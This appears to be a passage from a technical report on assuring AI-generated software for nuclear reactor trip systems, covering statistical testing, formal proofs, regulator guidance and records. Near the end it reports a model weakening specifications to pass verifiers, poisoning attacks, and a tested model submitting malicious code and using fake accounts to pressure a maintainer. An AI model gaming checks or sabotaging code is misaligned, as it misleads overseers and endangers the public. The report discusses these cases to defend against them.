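Littlewood and Strigini explain why testing cannot show that any complex software is extremely reliable. In their model, if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the assessor had no useful opinion of it beforehand, there is an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing.

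Finding and correcting faults helps less and less as a program improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the testing time needed was 22 times the average time between failures achieved after 40 failures, and 70 times the average achieved after 130. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

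In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. One copy would need to run for about 1.1 million years before testers could expect a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, which is that a much higher claim may be feasible if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly. With the same reliability target, one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. They warn that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that checking the answers takes time too.

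A reactor trip partly fits this exception because accidents are rare. If a simulated accident takes one minute, 46,000 tests take 32 days on one test bench. The 460,000 tests for a pfd of 10⁻⁵ take about 320 days, or 32 days on ten benches. That would be expensive but possible, so testing time alone does not explain the caution about claims below 10⁻⁴.

Adding test benches is easier than improving the assumptions. A team that runs ten times as many tests also needs a more accurate simulator, because an accident too rare to matter for a claim of 10⁻⁴ may matter for one of 10⁻⁵. The team may also need to be more certain that the expected results are right.

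Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied how an expert's doubt affects such claims. Suppose an expert believes that the pfd is at most *y*, but sees a probability *x* that this belief is wrong. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The probability that it fails on the next demand is then at most

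*x* + (1 − *x*)*y*.

If *y* is 10⁻⁵ and *x* is 0.01, the result is about 0.01, a thousand times worse than the expert's figure. This is very pessimistic, since a flawed simulator would rarely hide the failures of a program that fails every time. Even so, it shows that running more tests helps little once the main doubt is about the tests themselves, whether a person or a model wrote the program.

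Plants that need a lower probability of failure add another kind of protection. At Sizewell B, a British reactor, the protection as a whole needed a pfd of 10⁻⁷. According to ONR, the case typically combined 10⁻³ for the primary system with 10⁻⁴ for the secondary system, and relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. A project cannot reach such a low pfd by combining weak software systems. The common position rules out, for example, using four systems with a pfd of 10⁻¹ each in place of a single system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴. The four systems might fail at the same time, as separately written programs often do.

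### What a good process is worth in tests

Bayesian statistics can combine confidence in a process with test results. An assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability based on earlier evidence, and updates it as results arrive.

Let θ be the assessor's probability, before testing, that the trip program has no fault that any demand would trigger. To be conservative, assume that otherwise its pfd is just above 10⁻⁴. Among the programs that miss the target, these are the most likely to pass the tests. After *n* passes and no failures, the probability that the program is free of such faults is

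θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ).

The next table shows how many tests it takes to raise this to 99 percent.

| θ before testing | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24,000 |
| 0.5 | 46,000 |
| 0.1 | 68,000 |
| 0.01 | 92,000 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

Suppose an assessor would assign a θ of 0.9 to code from a good human team, but only 0.5 to generated code because nobody has evidence about its author. The generated code then needs 22,000 more tests. At a minute each, these take about 15 days, which is a short time in a project that lasts for years. An assessor who assigned it only 0.1 would require another 22,000. Testing can therefore make up for a fairly large loss of confidence, unless the assessor rules out a fault-free program from the start.

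But this applies only to faults that the tests can reveal. If the simulator never sends an off-scale reading, passing more tests does not make the program's handling of such readings more trustworthy. Confidence in that handling has to come from a competent person who thought about off-scale readings when writing the specification or planning the tests. If a project also leaves those tasks to a model, it loses evidence that testing cannot replace.

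It is also doubtful that many human teams deserve a θ of 0.9. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a team with no other supporting evidence would need to have written eight similar programs, all free of such faults. Few teams have written eight reactor trip programs, and nobody can be sure that all eight were free of faults. Littlewood and Strigini found that adding a realistic amount of process evidence to a long failure-free test increases the assessor's confidence, but not dramatically. An assessor who gives a human team a high prior should therefore have to justify it, just as a project would have to justify one for generated code.

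## What a formal proof would and would not establish

Adding more tests cannot remove doubt about the tests themselves, and good process records provide little evidence about any one program. A formal proof is a different kind of evidence because it covers every input. It starts from a formal specification, which states the required behaviour in a mathematical language, and shows step by step that the code always behaves that way. The strongest argument for accepting generated code is that, if a trusted program can check those steps, the claim that the code meets the specification no longer depends on the reliability of whoever wrote the code.

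It takes some effort to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, wherever it came from. A proof checker does the same for logical arguments. Lean, a widely used system, has a small core called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. If a model submits a hundred wrong proofs before a right one, the kernel should reject all hundred. An engineer worried about a bug in the kernel can run the proof through a second, independently written checker.

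Some verification tools give weaker evidence than a Lean proof. Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, use a solver, a large program that searches for a counterexample and reports whether one can exist. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recheck a Verus result outside Verus, while a Lean proof is a file that anyone can check. A project that does not want its argument to depend on the author's reliability should prefer a proof that anyone can check.

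### A specification for the voter

Dafny is still convenient for showing what a specification looks like, because engineers write the specification directly above the code. The names `valid` and `votes` mean the same as in the C code for REQ-15.

```dafny
method Vote(valid: nat, votes: nat) returns (trip: bool)
  requires votes <= valid <= 4
  ensures trip <==> (valid <= 1)
                 || (valid == 2 && votes >= 1)
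                 || (valid >= 3 && votes >= 2)
{
  var needed := if valid >= 3 then 2 else 1;
  trip := votes >= needed;
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which limits the inputs the proof must cover. The `ensures` clause is a postcondition, which must hold whenever the method finishes. The symbol `<==>` means "exactly when", so the clause is the voting table in one formula.

The code between the braces is the faulty voter from that C example. A proof has to deal with three cases:

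- With three or four valid channels, `needed` is 2, so the program trips exactly when there are two votes. This matches the specification.
- With two valid channels, `needed` is 1, and the program again matches.
- With one valid channel or none, the specification requires a trip whatever the votes. The program trips only if there is a vote, so it fails when `votes` is 0.

Dafny therefore rejects the program. If the engineer changes the last line to `trip := valid <= 1 || votes >= needed;`, all three cases hold and Dafny accepts it.

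The 81 voter tests would have found this fault too, so for a voter without memory the proof adds little. A proof is far more useful for the channel, which has too many states to test. To prove the hysteresis rule, an engineer shows that the output is right on the first cycle, and that if it is right on one cycle, it is right on the next. The second step has three cases: rates at or above *H*, at or below *L*, and between them. Together the two steps cover histories of any length. They would also expose the spike filter, which can prevent a required trip.

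### How the wrong voter can pass

Suppose someone changes the precondition to `requires votes <= valid && 2 <= valid <= 4`. The change may look reasonable, since the plant's operating rules might forbid running with fewer than two valid channels. Dafny then accepts the original faulty voter. The proof is sound, but it no longer covers the cases where the program is wrong. If three detectors lose power during an accident, the voter still waits for a vote.

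A model that has to produce code that a verifier accepts might add such a line itself, because doing so removes the error message. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can cheat by weakening the statement, leaving a step unproved, or adding a convenient axiom. The paper's system prevents this by freezing the statement before the proof begins and accepting only listed axioms. A nuclear project would need the same rules, and the people who approve the specification would have to approve the preconditions with it.

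A one-symbol error can be more serious. If the engineer types `==>` ("only if") instead of `<==>` ("if and only if"), the specification forbids unnecessary trips but never requires a trip, so the program `trip := false` satisfies it.

A simple way to look for such weaknesses is to check whether the specification rejects the wrong answer for each of the 81 combinations of channel outputs. The original rejects all 81 wrong answers. The version with `==>` accepts 54, one for each combination in which the voter should trip. The version with the narrower precondition leaves nine combinations uncovered. But whoever runs this check must know the right answers, so it would not reveal a misunderstanding about, say, whether a reading of zero is valid.

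### The Darlington shutdown software

Nuclear regulators have accepted mathematical verification of trip software before. The Darlington station in Ontario had the first nuclear safety systems in Canada that ran on software. By the late 1980s the plant was nearly ready and the software had passed extensive tests, but its requirements documents lacked detail and the regulator had no experience of judging such systems. On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, engineers verified the finished code. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the steps:

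1. The designers wrote a precise mathematical description of how each shutdown system should behave, in the form of tables.
2. A team of analysts worked out from the code what each subprogram did, and wrote that as tables too.
3. Another team, independent of the second, compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference.
4. The results went to the regulator in a walkthrough, with an independent consultant in the chair.

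The analysts in Step 2 described what the code did, regardless of what its programmers intended. The same method would work unchanged on generated code.

In *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, one of the engineers who did the work, describes how expensive it was. The two systems had about 20,000 lines of code between them, and the teams had almost no software tools. One routine with 34 executable lines needed about 21 pages of tables, and the full set filled 24 thick binders. Kelly puts the cost at $18 million or more in one place and upwards of $30 million in another, "with no increase in safety". Kelly also estimates the interest on the plant's construction debt at about $1.8 million a day, so a ten-day delay cost about as much as the lower figure.

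The verification satisfied the regulator that the systems would operate correctly and safely, and Darlington received a conditional licence. The licence allowed no changes to the shutdown software, because nobody could easily judge a change without repeating the whole verification. The operator had to redesign the software. Kelly's complaint about safety is one participant's opinion. Even if it is right, the verification gave the regulator grounds for a licence that testing alone had not provided.

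The 1990s redesign went better because engineers wrote the requirements and the design as tables from the start. *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012) explains that each table had to pass two checks. Its conditions had to cover every case, and no two could be true together. For the hysteresis rule, the conditions are *r* ≥ *H*, *r* ≤ *L* and *L* < *r* < *H*. If *H* and *L* are equal, the first two are both true when *r* has that value, so the second check would force someone to state that *H* must exceed *L*.

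Custom tools turned the tables into theorems for a proof program called PVS. Engineers used it to verify about 70 percent of the more than 200 blocks in the design, and argued the rest by hand, including much of the timing. They could rerun the proofs overnight after any change and see which had failed. Rerunning proofs this way would suit a project whose AI model can rewrite a function in minutes.

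However, the engineers repeated by hand everything the tools had done. Regulators give little credit for a tool if a single error in it could hide a fault, unless the project has qualified the tool. Lawford and Wassyng suggest using two different proof tools instead. They also advise against reducing testing, because tests run the real system rather than the model used in a proof.

### Sizewell B and CompCert

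A proof about source code does not show that the compiler translated the code correctly, and the Darlington method assumed that it did. At Sizewell B, engineers checked the translation by converting both the source code and the machine code in the memory chips into the notation of a static analyser called MALPAS, then comparing the two. They also used MALPAS to check the source code of the primary protection system against its specification. This approach does not require a qualified compiler, but the comparison covers only one program and must be repeated after each change.

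CompCert, the compiler that TELEPERM XS uses, takes the opposite approach, with one proof that covers every program it compiles. Its developers proved that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source does, so each later project can benefit from the proof without repeating it.

CompCert's main proof does not cover the assembler and linker, which finish the translation into machine code. It also applies only to programs whose behavior the C language defines. If a model writes a smoothing routine that reads past the end of its list of ten readings, C does not define what happens, so the proof does not apply. The project has to rule out such errors separately, by proof or static analysis.

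### How well models write proofs

The Darlington teams needed dozens of people for the mathematics. AI models now do this kind of work quickly and cheaply, at least on small programs. The table compares the best earlier results with those from 2026. In most of these tasks, the system is given the code and its specification and must write the proof.

| Benchmark | Tool or language | Earlier best result | Latest result |
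|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Dafny | about 68% | about 89% |
| VeriContest | Verus | 13.8% (May 2026) | 49 of the 50 problems with the longest proofs |
| VeriContest, restated | Lean | none | all 1,325 theorems |
| VERINA | Lean | 96.8% (2025) | all 189 tasks |
| AlgoVeri | Lean | 62% | all 77 tasks |
| NTP4VC | Lean | 3% | 597 of 600 tasks |
| CLEVER | Lean | 54% | 113 of 143 tasks |

The Dafny figures come from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which reports 89 percent for the best single model and 96 percent for all the tested models combined. They are probably out of date, given how quickly results have improved elsewhere. The low Verus figure, from May, comes from *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of about a thousand programming contest problems. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had largely solved its proof task with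 Claude Opus 5.5. Part of that improvement comes from letting models check their work and try again, since the May score allowed a single attempt without feedback. The last four rows are from Ganguly and colleagues, whose system uses a model called Fable 5. The counts in those rows include a few statements that the system proved to be false.

The cost has fallen even more sharply. Serbanuta and colleagues paid $1,792 for all 1,325 Lean proofs. The median cost per proof was $1.20, and the median time was 3.4 minutes. A cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its lowest effort setting, proved all 50 theorems that had taken longest. Contest problems are much simpler than a shutdown system with 84 inputs, but the proof is unlikely to be the expensive part of verifying a page of trip logic.

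These results depend on accurate translation as well as proof. The researchers converted each Rust program into Lean and proved theorems about the Lean version. They ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases and found no differences from the originals, but for the other 902 programs they relied on the translator to be correct. The tools had no model of floating-point numbers, which computers usually use to store fractions, so one square root had to be rewritten as a whole-number calculation. A flux-rate program that used floating-point arithmetic would have the same problem.

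Provers still fail fairly often on harder programs. Ganguly and colleagues built a new test from Rust programs with fixed-size numbers, loops and operations that can fail, all of which a trip program would contain. The system that had almost completed the older benchmarks proved 52.7 percent of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes allowed for each. It proved 84 percent of statements about edge cases, but only 31 percent of those that set out explicit contracts, which are closest to what a trip function needs. Some of the unproved statements may be false.

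A failed proof attempt at least creates no false assurance. The project can then give the model more time or ask for simpler code.

### Models that write the specification too

The good scores mostly concern proofs that code meets a specification that already existed. Writing the specification is harder to automate and to check. In May, the best model on *VeriContest* wrote correct code from an English description 97.5 percent of the time but a correct specification only 57 percent of the time. It completed code, specification and proof together for 6.8 percent of problems. Newer models would very likely do better, though the October results do not measure this.

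A high verification rate can hide missing specifications. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and had it write programs using Dafny. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. Of those, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, and only 1.9 percent had one that referred to a named specification. Dafny had confirmed properties such as termination, but for most of the programs it had no general statement of the right answer to check. The example in the system's prompt also had no postcondition, so the model was following the example it was given.

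The same researchers then tested their own system, which requires every program to have a postcondition tied to a named specification. Even so, 11 percent of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 15 percent on another. The researchers give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes verification, even though it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

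The English requirements can also be wrong. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, turn 58 requirements for aerospace control programs into checks on the C code. The verifier reached a result for 27 of them, the same number as NASA's tools, and 46 of the checks were logically equivalent to ones that engineers had written. One of the model's mistakes came from following a document that described voting among three redundant signals so loosely that any difference counted as an error, whereas the code took the majority value and treated the odd signal out as faulty.

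People had also made mistakes in the NASA work. They had connected part of one check to a constant 0 where the logic needed to add 1, so the check could have missed dangerous inputs. They had also assumed that an aircraft's weight is above zero. This is sensible, but the requirements don't state it, and an engineer who adds an unstated assumption may be either filling a gap in the requirements or hiding one.

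### Extracting a formal model from generated code

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to spare developers the formal notation. Claude Opus 4.8 writes ordinary Java within a restricted style. Other software extracts a model of the program's states and transitions, and three verifiers examine it. One checks individual methods against their contracts, another looks for deadlocks (states in which the program can do nothing further) and endless internal loops, and the third proves properties of the whole state machine. Any failure goes back to the language model as an instruction for the next draft.

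The researchers tried this on a ground robot, a chemical detector and a safety controller for an underwater vehicle, each with roughly 220 to 620 lines of Java. All 15 runs produced verified code after two or three drafts. None of 30 single drafts passed. In another 15 runs, the model received only compiler and extraction errors, and every run failed at least one verifier.

The runs show that the feedback works, but the first drafts were probably less dangerous than these numbers suggest. All ten drafts for the ground robot used a name that is reserved in the verifiers, and all ten for the chemical detector failed to compile. In another case, a verifier flagged an empty final state that was harmless in the Java code.

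Early versions of the method also generated checks that were always true, such as a test for valid data defined as "true". The researchers strengthened the checks and added an audit to catch empty ones. They have not shown that an extracted model always means the same as the Java it came from, and they describe the results as evidence for an engineer to review. They say certification would also need process evidence, qualified tools, validated requirements and independence. A project could use such a method to find faults in a draft, but should not yet treat a pass as a proof about the code in the plant.

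### What stays open after a proof

Even a perfect proof establishes only that the code, as the prover represents it, meets the specification. The next table lists what can still go wrong with the flux-rate trip.

| Open question | How the trip could still fail | Does human-written code share the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the specification what the plant needs? | It treats a reading of zero as valid | Yes |
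| Is the specification strong enough? | It never requires a trip | Yes, though the risk grows if a model writes the specification too |
| Does the proof use the computer's real arithmetic? | Rounding hides a rise just above *H* | Yes |
| Is the answer on time? | The correct trip signal arrives too late | Yes |
| Does the hardware work? | A memory fault changes the stored output | Yes |
| Does the machine code match the source? | The compiler drops the last row of the voting table | Yes |
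| Are the assumptions about sensors true? | A smart sensor keeps sending an old value | Yes |

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can miss faults caused by rounding. One of the aerospace programs that Wang and colleagues examined picks the middle of three redundant signals by choosing the one closest to their average. NASA's tools found no fault when they treated the numbers as exact fractions. But if one signal is enormous, floating-point addition rounds the other two away, and the program can pick the smallest signal instead of the middle one. A verifier that modelled floating-point numbers found this fault. Comparing the signals with each other instead of with their average avoids it.

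A Dafny postcondition describes the program's result but not how long the program takes to produce it, so timing needs a separate analysis. Engineers can calculate the longest time that each path through the program could take on the plant's processor. A proof that the voter returns the right answer also does not rule out a line of code that overwrites another program's memory, unless the specification limits what the code may change.

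These gaps exist whether an engineer or a model wrote the code. If a regulator rejected a proof of generated code because it does not cover timing, the regulator would have to reject a proof of an engineer's code for the same reason. Authorship does matter when a model writes both the code and the specification, because the proof then shows only that two pieces of the model's work agree.

Generated code and human-written code still differ when people write the specification, though by less. If the specification leaves a choice open and the model makes that choice without flagging it, the verifier will accept whichever option the model picked. A project that relies on proof therefore needs a more complete specification for generated code than it might need for code written by its own staff.

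### What chapter 1.9 of the common position credits

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software revised its chapter on formal methods for the 2026 edition. The task force accepts that a mathematical proof can show that code completely and correctly implements its specification. It also sees benefits before any code exists, such as checking that requirements do not conflict, or proving from the specification that the system cannot reach an unsafe state. For the voter, engineers could prove that one false trip signal can never shut down the plant while at least three channels are valid. If the proof failed, they would have found a mistake in the specification.

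According to the chapter, no current theory covers every feature of a real system, and a proof compares the code with a reference that may not reflect what nuclear safety requires. Under clause 1.9.3.1, any credit for a formal method therefore depends on the specific evidence it produced and what that evidence contributes to the safety demonstration. Clause 1.9.3.2 requires a project to identify what the formal specification leaves out, including time-critical events and resource use, and to specify it another way. Under clause 1.9.3.3, the project must also document the other limitations of its methods and tools.

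Two further requirements could be difficult for the newest tools to meet. Clause 1.9.3.5 requires objective evidence that the chosen method has succeeded in an earlier application with comparable properties. For PVS and tables, Darlington is such an application. Contest problems in Lean are a poor match for reactor protection, so a project using Lean would need closer examples. Clause 1.9.3.7 requires all the technical staff involved to be able to understand the notation for the system requirements. Many instrument engineers would not understand a Lean theorem, though they could probably understand a voting table with a precise meaning.

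The task force recommends tools that can animate a specification, that is, run it so people can watch how it behaves. An instrument engineer could enter a reading of zero, see the channel report a valid signal, and object. For methods that combine a graphical notation with automatic code generation, the task force also recommends testing, inspection and static analysis to find semantic errors. The rest of the common position, including its rules on testing and validation, still applies to code with a proof.

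## The tools and records a project would need

A proof does not cover the requirements, the timing, the compiler or the hardware, which need other checks. A project could arrange those checks so that its safety demonstration never relies on the model being right. For the flux-rate trip, the work could take eight steps.

| Step | Output | Who checks it | Tool to qualify | Does the tool exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
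| 1. Approve requirements | Numbered requirements, including startup and invalid signals | Instrument engineers and validators | Very little: a document database | Yes |
| 2. Write the formal specification | A table or formula for each output | A second engineer, and instrument engineers who watch it run | Table checker, animation tool | Yes, Darlington used table checks |
| 3. Generate the code | C code in a restricted style | The engineer who adopts it | The program that enforces the style | Yes, but no model is qualified |
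| 4. Run static analysis | A list of warnings, each with an answer | The verification team | Static analyser, timing analyser | Yes |
| 5. Prove the channel, test every voter case | A proof file and 81 test results | A proof checker, and engineers who read the theorem | Proof checker, translator from C | Yes, but AI-written proofs of trip code are research |
| 6. Compile, then compare with the source | Machine code and a comparison report | The verification team | Compiler or comparison tool | Yes, CompCert and MALPAS |
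| 7. Test against the requirements | Tests with expected results | A separate team that has not seen the code | Test bench, coverage tool | Yes |
| 8. Run statistical tests on the plant's hardware | About 46,000 simulated accidents for a pfd of 10⁻⁴ | The independent confidence-building team | Accident simulator, program that judges the results | Yes, but each plant needs its own |

Nuclear projects have already used several of these tools. Running all of them together on code from a language model is still research.

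### From requirements to machine code

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software recommends that coding start only after the verification team has approved the design. Developers can still have the model write throwaway code earlier to expose gaps in the requirements.

The code for the plant has to stay within a restricted form of C. The task force prohibits dynamic memory, requires arrays of fixed length, and allows each subroutine in a safety system only one entry point and one return point. It also prohibits "dynamic computation of indexes", which affects how the trip stores its last ten readings. A model may well write a ring buffer, a common method in ordinary software:

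```c
buf[i] = reading;      /* overwrite the oldest reading */
i = (i + 1) % 10;
```

The program calculates `i` as it runs, so a fault in `i` could put the reading in the wrong part of memory. A version that follows the rule moves every reading along by one place:

```c
buf[9] = buf[8];
buf[8] = buf[7];       /* and so on, down to buf[1] = buf[0] */
buf[0] = reading;
```

This is longer, but a reviewer can see every address. A simple program can reject the ring buffer before anyone spends time on it.

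The task force also requires fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled whole numbers, unless the project can show that floating-point arithmetic contributes to safety. Fixed-point arithmetic suits proof tools that cannot handle floating-point numbers.

The project must use the same compiler version for everything that runs on one processor. Any optimisation must be provably correct, and the task force recommends that safety systems avoid optimisation altogether. Unoptimised machine code usually follows the source more closely, which makes the two easier to compare.

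### Why the checkers become a shared weakness

A careful programmer prevents many faults before the checks begin. If nobody can vouch for the model, the project has to rely more on the checks to catch faults.

Suppose the checks accept every correct draft and one wrong draft in 100. If a fraction *w* of the drafts are wrong, the fraction of accepted drafts that are wrong is

0.01*w* / (0.01*w* + 1 − *w*).

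If one draft in five is wrong, about one in 400 of the drafts that pass the checks will still be wrong. If nine drafts in ten are wrong, that rises to about one in 12 with the same checks. A project therefore still has a reason to choose a good model and write good prompts.

The calculation also treats each draft as a fresh attempt, but in practice a model revises its code in response to error messages until the checks pass. These revisions can make errors that the checks miss more likely, so the true figure could be worse.

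All four channels run code that has passed the same analyser and the same proof tool. If the supplier of the backup system also uses those tools, a gap in one of them could let the same kind of fault into both systems. The task force warns that a verification tool may be unable to reveal some faults. A tool may also report one example of an error and omit similar ones until somebody corrects the first and reruns the tool. Even a certificate for the tool may not give enough confidence without independent checks of its output.

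The formal specification is another possible shared weakness. If the project ran it as a program to produce the expected results for 46,000 simulated accidents, any mistake in the specification would reappear in those results. The test team should instead write its own small reference program from the approved requirements, without looking at the formal specification.

Other precautions are fairly cheap. The project can run a second analyser from another company, recheck proofs with a second proof checker, and rerun every check after each correction. It can also occasionally plant known faults in copies of the code and count how many the checks miss.

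### Records of the model's work

The model leaves no reliable account of its reasons, so the project has to save what went in and what came out.

| Record | What to save | How the project could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, its settings and the software around it | Find other code from the same model |
| Prompts | The full text, including templates and standing instructions | Trace a fault to a bad instruction |
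| Context | Every file, search result and error message the model received | Show whether it had an old requirement or a hidden test |
| Rejected outputs | Each draft and the reason for rejecting it | Learn the model's usual mistakes, and disclose evidence against the code |
| Human edits | Each change to a draft, with a name and a reason | Show who decided what, and what needs checking again |

The task force points out that manual changes to a tool's output may escape normal verification. For example, an engineer might correct a comparison in the trip code after the proof has finished, and the proof would then apply only to the old version. To catch such edits, the project can calculate a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes when the file does. The build should stop if a file's hash differs from the one the checkers recorded.

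### When a company withdraws the model

AI companies regularly replace the models they host, and customers usually cannot keep a copy. The trip software keeps working after its model is replaced, but the project can no longer rerun a prompt to investigate a fault. The project should therefore do some of this work while the model is still available, for example by saving 50 or 100 extra drafts of each function, along with the results of rewording the prompt.

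The project should keep everything else it needs to check and rebuild the code, including the specification, proofs, tests, compiler, analysers and test bench, as well as computers that can run them. If the model is open-weight, the project can also keep the weights and the software that runs them.

A replacement model needs its own evaluation. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Idaho National Laboratory framework for choosing such evaluations. It combines automatic tests with expert reviews, and includes requalification and comparisons with past performance. The framework covers language models in nuclear work generally, not code. It allows a limited set of evaluations for a minor update to a well-established model. A project could apply this by giving each new version the same requirements with known answers.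 The results would show whether the new model is worth using, but they would not reduce the checks needed on any code it writes.

### A patch after twenty years

Suppose that in 2046 the plant fits new neutron detectors with a wider range, so `MAX_READING` has to change. By then, the model is no longer available and most of the engineers have left. The task force requires the licensee to document, before the system first operates, how it will control changes throughout the system's life. For this change, the licensee could use the following method.

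1. Rebuild the existing program with the stored compiler, and confirm that the result matches the machine code in the plant exactly. If it doesn't, the archive is incomplete.
2. Change the requirement and the specification, then list everything that depends on the range. For example, the sum of ten larger readings might overflow.
3. Edit the code by hand or have a current model draft the change. Either way, treat the result as new code.
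4. Rerun the static analysis, proofs and tests, and investigate anything that now fails.
5. Compile the program. If the project has to use a newer compiler, it must retest all the affected software unless it can show that the machine code has not changed.
6. Run a new series of statistical tests, and have an independent assessor review the change.

None of this requires the original model, just as a patch to hand-written code does not require the original programmer. The greater risk is that the old checking tools will no longer run. The task force recommends tools that depend as little as possible on a particular operating system, and a licensee could rehearse the first step every few years. The risk is smaller for a proof file, because the rules for checking it are short enough for somebody to write a new checker.

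### Protecting the development environment

An attacker could sabotage the trip code before it reaches the plant, for example by poisoning the model, which means planting text in its training data so that it writes harmful code when its input contains certain words. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has studied such attacks with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and its *Updates on AISI's work* reports that they may be easier to carry out than people previously believed.

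A poisoned model might add a line that blocks the trip after four particular readings in a row. With 16-bit readings there are 2⁶⁴ possible sequences of four, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so random accident scenarios would almost certainly never trigger the line. But a coverage report would show that the line had never run, and a proof covering every history of readings would fail. A cleverer attacker would choose something the proof leaves out, such as a loop that delays the output, which the project would have to catch with its timing analysis.

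An attacker could also break into the company that hosts the model, alter the model's answers, or read prompts that describe the plant's protection. Running an open-weight model on computers with no outside connection prevents this, though the model could still be poisoned. The project might give up little capability by doing so, since UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

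The model may act against its instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. A trip project has no reason to allow internet access or switch off the model's cyber safeguards, both of which the testers did deliberately, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

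Such behaviour does not seem to be routine. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four models tested as coding assistants. But asking a model how it would behave is a poor safeguard. In the simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), Mythos 5 often attacked even where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

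The safest arrangement is one in which the model only receives and returns text and cannot run commands. If the project uses a coding agent, it should have write access only to a drafts folder. Otherwise the agent could change the tests, the specification or the analyser's settings as easily as the code. The task force requires two people to be present whenever anyone has physical access to a safety system, and a project could apply the same rule to the computer that builds the final program.

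### Safety arguments drafted by AI

A model could also draft the safety demonstration. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that this works. They found 14 publications, eight of which described a study of effectiveness. Some studies tested models on the notation for safety arguments, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments, or objections to arguments, that people had already written.

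In one of these, a model had to find objections to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully identified more than half of the known ones. But the published examples were older than the models' training data, so a model may have been repeating what it had read, and they were far smaller than real safety cases. Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody had shown the method to be effective, and that it might reduce safety or fail to save money.

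The models in those studies are now old, and newer ones would surely find more objections. Graydon and Lehman's other concern is less dated. They argue that the thinking is the hard part of a safety argument. They add that supervising a model is a different task from writing the argument, and that researchers have not measured how well people do it. They also suggest a fairer comparison, in which people work with a checklist of common objections.

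Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, object to any use of generative AI in nuclear licensing. In their view, the documents exist so that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks, and a generated document can be complete without anyone having gained that understanding. They also expect reviewers to trust fluent text too readily, and careful review to take longer than writing the document by hand. For the claim about time, they cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. That study used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about how much time a current model would save, but the objection about understanding applies however good the model is.

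Supporters reply that people remain in charge. Lloyd's Register, which is working with Microsoft, describes the model's output as drafts for engineers to review and refine. Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, responds directly to the NASA work, arguing that models can usefully draft trace tables and safety arguments if engineers restrict them to verifiable sources.

That restriction would prevent invented evidence, but an argument can be wrong even if all its evidence is real. For example, a model could cite the real results of the 81 voter tests without accounting for memory that somebody had added to the voter. An engineer should therefore write the claims and arguments, and list possible objections, before asking a model to look for more objections. The model can also format the document and check its references, which is much less risky.

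### An AI reviewer in the car industry

*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes how engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia classified an AI tool that reviews software requirements for cars. The tool checks whether requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down, but it cannot edit them. The engineers divided its operation into eight phases. Five are ordinary deterministic software, two are mixed, and the language model dominates only one.

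ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, classifies a tool with two questions:

- Could the tool introduce an error or fail to reveal one? Di Miscio and Saracino answer yes.
- How likely is it that people or other tools would prevent or detect that error? They answer that confidence is high, because of the tool's design, controls on its use and later checks.

Together, these answers give the lowest tool confidence level, TCL1, for which the standard requires no qualification. The engineers expect this level, but it is not an assessor's decision. They also state that the tool must not be the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

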